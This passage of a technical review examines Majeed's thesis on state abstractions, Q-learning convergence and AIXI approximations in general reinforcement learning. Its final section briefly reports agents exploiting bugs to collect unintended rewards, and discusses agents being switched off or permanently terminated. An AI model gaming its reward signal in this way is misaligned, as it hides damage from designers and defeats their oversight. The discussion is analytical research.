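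Majeed describes the new limit as logarithmic in the number of actions. More exactly, it grows with the sixth power of the logarithm. Doubling the number of actions from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the new limit by about 77%, whereas it would square the old one.

With 1,024 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1% of the largest possible value), the old limit allows 2 million bins for each of 1,024 values, and the new one about 2 billion bins for each of two values. The table compares these with the other maps.

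| What the state records | Limit on the number of states |
|---|---|
| Rounded values of all actions (ESA) | 10^6452 |
| The same values, sorted from best to worst | 10^3812 |
| Rounded optimal value, best action and set of near-optimal actions | 4×10^317 |
| Rounded values of the next binary digit | 4×10^18 |
| Rounded optimal value, best digit and set of near-optimal digits | 1.6×10^10 |

For the fourth row, the formula as printed in Theorem 9.11 gives 7×10^18, because it rounds 10.01 up to 11 before taking the sixth power.

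Reducing the choice to two actions lengthens the planning horizon. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter for roughly 100 steps, and with λ = 0.99^(1/10) they matter for roughly 1,000. Value iteration therefore needs about ten times as many sweeps, though each sweep compares only two actions per state. The table is also still too large to store, since 4×10^18 states take up 500 petabytes even at one bit per state. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* cautions that the limit is huge for any reasonable choice of γ and ε.

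The limit is this large partly because ESA's formula assumes that values can reach 1/(1−λ), which is nearly 1,000 here. By Lemma 9.7, they never exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100, because a reward can arrive only at every tenth step. Leaving out the bins that no value can reach makes the limit about 100 times smaller, or 4×10^16.

The last row of the table comes from the December 2021 paper, in which Majeed and Hutter combined binary digits with their map based on near-optimal actions. That map's limit contains the factor A · 2^(A−1), which is only 4 when there are two actions. In the notation used here, the result is at most

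16(d+1−γ)³/(γε(1−γ)³)

states. A policy for 1.6×10^10 states fits in 2 gigabytes. Computing it is much harder, since the surrogate MDP could have up to 2.6×10^20 transition probabilities for each of the two digits. Majeed and Hutter suggest that this may be the smallest limit that still allows planning with a surrogate MDP, but they have no matching lower bound. They also leave open whether a map can reach it without splitting actions into digits.

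## Learning, and the distance to a working AIXI-style agent

The limits on the number of states assume that the agent already has a map from histories to states and its surrogate MDP. An agent in an unfamiliar environment starts with neither. Learning the surrogate, or just its action values, is manageable once the agent has a suitable map. Finding the map is much harder, and Majeed offers only tentative algorithms for it.

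### Learning by counting

An agent with a map can estimate the surrogate MDP by recording the reward and the next state each time it takes action a in state s. It estimates r̄(sa) as the average of those rewards, and μ̄(s′ | sa) as the fraction of those times that the next state was s′.

In the four-observation example, 00 accounts for two thirds of the visits to state 0 in the long run, and 10 for the rest. The agent therefore estimates that state 0 follows itself a third of the time and has an average reward of 0.158. Neither estimate is correct after 00 or after 10, but together with the matching estimates for state 1, they give the correct values of 4.74 and 5.26.

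Hutter proved that such counts converge under fairly weak conditions, even in some environments that change over time. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often, and how it explores determines the dispersion distribution B and thus the surrogate it learns. The choice of exploration method matters little with a Q-uniform map, because the guarantee holds for every B, but it matters a lot with a value-uniform map.

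Counting can also take a very long time. In the worst case, even the smallest limit in the last section leaves 1.6×10^10 states, each with two choices. Visiting each choice 1,000 times would take 3.2×10^13 steps, or about 1,000 years at 1,000 steps per second.

### Q-learning on states that are not Markov

Q-learning skips the surrogate and estimates the action values directly. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r′ and arriving in state s′, the agent replaces its estimate q(sa) with

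q(sa) + α [r′ + γ maxₐ′ q(s′a′) − q(sa)],

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The estimate moves part of the way toward a target, r′ + γ maxₐ′ q(s′a′). Standard convergence proofs assume Markov states, so that the average target depends only on s and a. In a Q-uniform abstraction, it may also depend on the history.

Majeed's Theorem 7.4 shows that Q-learning can still converge to Q* with probability 1 if the abstraction is exactly Q-uniform, the rewards are bounded, and the agent keeps returning to every state and trying every action there. The step sizes must also sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with a step size of 1/n on the n-th visit.

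The proof uses the operation F_h, which replaces the estimate q(sa) with the average target after history h. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, their average targets differ by at most γd, so F_h is a contraction. F_h also leaves the true values unchanged, because they satisfy the Bellman equation after every history. So although F_h depends on the history, it always moves the estimates toward the true values. The remaining noise averages out to zero, and convergence then follows from a standard theorem by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis.

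Suppose the estimates in the four-observation process are 8 for state 0 and 3 for state 1. The larger of the two errors is then 3.26. The average target for state 0 is 5.19 after observation 00 and 2.70 after observation 10. These targets are far apart, but they differ from the true value of 4.74 by only 0.45 and 2.04, both below 0.9 × 3.26 = 2.94. Once the estimates are correct, the average target is 4.74 after either observation.

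Majeed ran this process 40 times from these starting values, and the averaged estimates converged to the true ones. He then ran the key-entry process 50 times with γ = 0.9, a minimum acceptance probability of 0.01 and initial estimates of zero. Q-learning again found the right values, which for a wrong key are −2.1, −3 and −3 in the three states. (The thesis lists the first as −2, but its own rewards give −3 + 0.9 × 1.)

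The second simulation is a weaker test than it looks. If the agent keeps pressing wrong keys at some minimum rate, the share of accepted keys eventually falls below 0.01, though this may take a very long time if mistakes are rare. From then on, the acceptance probability stays at its minimum and the three states are Markov, although the four-observation process remains non-Markov.

### How far the convergence result reaches

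Majeed calls exact Q-uniformity both necessary and sufficient for Q-learning to converge. It is necessary for converging to Q*, since one number can't equal the different values of several histories. Without it, Q-learning may still converge to something else.

Later work makes this clearer. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) considers an agent that computes its next state from its current state, its action and the new observation. It splits each Q-learning update into the usual MDP term and an offset due to the missing Markov property. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves that Q-learning converges to a limit in ergodic environments, roughly those whose long-run averages settle down.

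That limit need not be optimal. For states made from a fixed window of recent observations, the 2023 paper cites a proof of near-optimality under "filter stability", meaning that beliefs about the hidden situation gradually stop depending on their starting point. These results apply to many maps that Theorem 7.4 excludes, but they require long-run averages to converge, which Theorem 7.4 does not.

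Theorem 7.4 also excludes approximate uniformity, where the update targets differ slightly between histories. A small change to the proof seems to extend it to this case. Suppose the true values in each state agree to within η, and compare the estimates with the midpoints of those values. The average target computed from the midpoints is off by at most (1+γ)η/2, and repeated updates can multiply this error by at most 1/(1−γ). Adding the η/2 between a midpoint and the true values gives a total error of at most η/(1−γ), the same bound as for the surrogate MDP. The estimates may keep drifting, but they would eventually stay within about this distance of the true values.

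### Finding the map

The extreme map is built from Q*, but an agent that knew Q* would already know the best action and would not need the surrogate MDP. The smaller map in Majeed and Hutter's December 2021 paper has the same problem, and they call learning the map "orthogonal to this work".

In chapter 10, Majeed discusses how an agent might search for a map, using algorithms that he says have no rigorously proven guarantees. A-LEO (Abstraction Learning with Extended Order) compares candidate maps from a list, two at a time. It runs Q-learning on both maps and on their product, whose states record the states of both. For example, one map might record whether a door is locked and the other the color of the walls. If only the lock matters, the first map has the same action values as the product and the second does not, so A-LEO keeps the first. If both maps match the product's action values,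 it keeps the one with fewer states.

If neither map agrees with the product, the agent needs information from both. A-LEO still keeps the smaller one, which a better map may replace later. Majeed conjectures that this works if the list contains the best map, meaning the coarsest one that is Q-uniform. Even then, the agent might have to rule out all the other maps before it could confirm that it had found the best one.

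With real data, the agent can only check whether values agree to within some ε. Map 1 may then be close to map 2, and map 2 to map 3, without map 1 being close to map 3. Majeed therefore sorts the maps one by one into groups whose members are all close to each other. Theorem 10.11 states that the best map comes first in the resulting order, together with any equivalent maps. The proof assumes that adding detail to the best map changes its action values by at most ε, but this can fail because the surrogate's values can be off by up to ε/(1−γ), which is 10ε when γ = 0.9.

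Another version of A-LEO prefers whichever map has values closer to those of the product. It is meant to work even if the best map isn't on the list, but Majeed only conjectures that it ranks all maps consistently.

Using Q-learning for the comparisons is also a problem, because most candidates will not be Q-uniform and Theorem 7.4 therefore doesn't guarantee that their values converge. The 2023 theorem might guarantee convergence in ergodic environments, but the limit can depend on how the agent behaves, and A-LEO changes the agent's behavior whenever it switches maps.

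The other algorithm, AL-MDL, uses the minimum description length principle, which trades accuracy against simplicity. It picks the map ψ with the lowest value of

MSE(ψ) + α K(ψ).

MSE is the average squared difference between the estimated action values and the discounted rewards the agent later collected. K is the length of the shortest program that computes the map, and α here sets the penalty for each extra bit. No general procedure can compute K, so AL-MDL would need a substitute for it.

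The score has other weaknesses. The estimates are for optimal behavior, while the collected rewards also reflect the agent's exploration, so even a perfect map can score badly. MSE is also an average, so its weight relative to K doesn't grow with more data. With α = 0.01, a map that needs 100 more bits must always reduce the MSE by 1 to score equally well. AL-MDL could therefore settle permanently on a map that is too coarse.

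### Approximations of AIXI

The thesis's theorems could in principle help with the planning part of an AIXI approximation, though the thesis does not build one. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, and not in each one. With the extreme map for AIXI's mixture ξ, the uplifted policy's discounted reward, averaged in this way, would be at most ε below AIXI's. But building the map requires the optimal action values in ξ, which nobody can compute.

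Practical approximations of AIXI have used other methods. Veness and colleagues published the first tractable one, MC-AIXI-CTW, in 2011. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, which are models that predict from a limited number of recent symbols. It plans by sampling possible futures.

Other researchers worked on agents that learn their own map, following Hutter's feature reinforcement learning. Nguyen, in *Feature reinforcement learning agents*, found problems with the original scores for candidate maps and built an agent that used random search to find good context trees. Nguyen's next algorithm, CTMRL, computes the best tree directly, in time proportional to the amount of data.

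Nguyen also proved regret bounds, which A-LEO lacks. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the right states, their dynamics and the best policy from the start. Over T steps, Nguyen's best algorithms for choosing among candidate maps have regret of order T^(1/2), compared with T^(2/3) for an earlier method. Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1,000 instead of 10,000 after a million steps.

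Daswani used maps that can remember events from long ago, along with a new score based on values. With this score, the agent did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on POCMAN, a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze. For very large environments, Daswani assumed that an oracle tells the agent the value of any state-action pair during training. This avoids the circularity of the extreme map, but only by supplying the values that the agent is supposed to learn. The agent still needed computing time to search randomly for a map and memory to store the whole uncompressed history.

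The most relevant agent since the thesis is Φ-AIXI-CTW. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng tested it on controlling epidemics in large contact networks in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). The agent starts with a large set of yes-or-no questions about the history and keeps those that help predict rewards, with an adjustment so that rare but important rewards still count. The answers to the remaining questions form the state. A mixture of context trees predicts the next state and reward, and the agent plans by sampling futures, as MC-AIXI-CTW does.

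Φ-AIXI-CTW models its states as an MDP and chooses them for how well they predict rewards, not for Q-uniformity, although Yang-Zhao had worked with Majeed and Hutter on when learning with features converges. Choosing states this way can merge histories that should stay separate. Suppose there are two junctions, and the agent has to turn left at one and right at the other to get a reward a step later. Neither turn earns anything immediately, so a score based on reward prediction doesn't distinguish the junctions. A Q-uniform map would separate them, because the same turn has a different value at each.

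*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) describes Φ-AIXI-CTW as the best approximation of AIXI at the time. Φ-AIXI-CTW's set of questions stays fixed after the initial selection, and the paper extends the method to let the agent take in new knowledge as it runs.

More recent work is mostly theoretical. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all possible plans. Kim and Lee proved in 2026 that an agent called AIQI eventually gets within ε of the best possible value if its prior gives some weight to the truth. AIQI predicts future returns directly, without modeling the environment, and is the first agent of this kind with an optimality proof for general reinforcement learning. Like Majeed's maps, it relies on action values, but it predicts them from histories without a fixed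 table of states.

None of these agents uses a Q-uniform map with a guaranteed limit on its size. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues still called the algorithms they discuss in connection with AIXI "impractical".

### Rewards, traps and termination

Majeed assumes the reward signal is given and argues that designers can usually tell success from failure. For example, they can reward a household robot for a clean room and withhold the reward if it broke something. This only works if they notice the damage, and Majeed acknowledges that agents have exploited bugs to collect rewards in ways nobody wanted. A Q-uniform map could make such problems harder to spot, because if the reward signal doesn't reflect the damage, histories with and without it can have the same action values and be mapped to the same state.

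The assumption that the agent is separate from its environment also leaves out the ways a real environment might alter the agent's program or use up its computing power.

The thesis's strict standard of optimality deals with traps only for a planner that knows the environment. For a learner, Theorem 7.4 rules out traps by assuming that every state stays reachable whatever the agent does. The thesis gives no guarantee for an agent that is still learning in an environment where mistakes can be permanent.

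Avoiding risky exploration isn't a complete answer either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI almost certain that it will never get another reward if it departs from some fixed policy. If that policy earns a reasonable amount of reward, AIXI follows it forever and never discovers that it could have departed from it and still been rewarded. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* therefore goes too far when it says that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which its prior gives some weight.

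In the last chapter, Majeed proposes studying "mortal" agents, whose interaction with the environment can end. The agents in the thesis interact with their environment forever. If someone switches such an agent off and on again, it can notice a gap in its experience and learn from a low reward afterwards. It can't learn from a permanent shutdown, because it has no experience afterwards. Majeed suggests modeling termination as a special percept that repeats forever, and using a map that separates safe states from unsafe ones. The agent would need to believe in advance that termination is possible, or remember similar situations. It couldn't learn the value of a fatal action by counting or Q-learning, since both require trying every action repeatedly.

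Majeed also suggests combining several maps into a hierarchy, and letting the environment give no reward at all when designers don't know what a step is worth. The agent would then fill in its own value, although Majeed leaves open how to define it. Another proposal is to accept policies that become near-optimal only in the limit. This might reduce the number of states, but it would bring back the weaker standards that don't penalize jumping into a trap.
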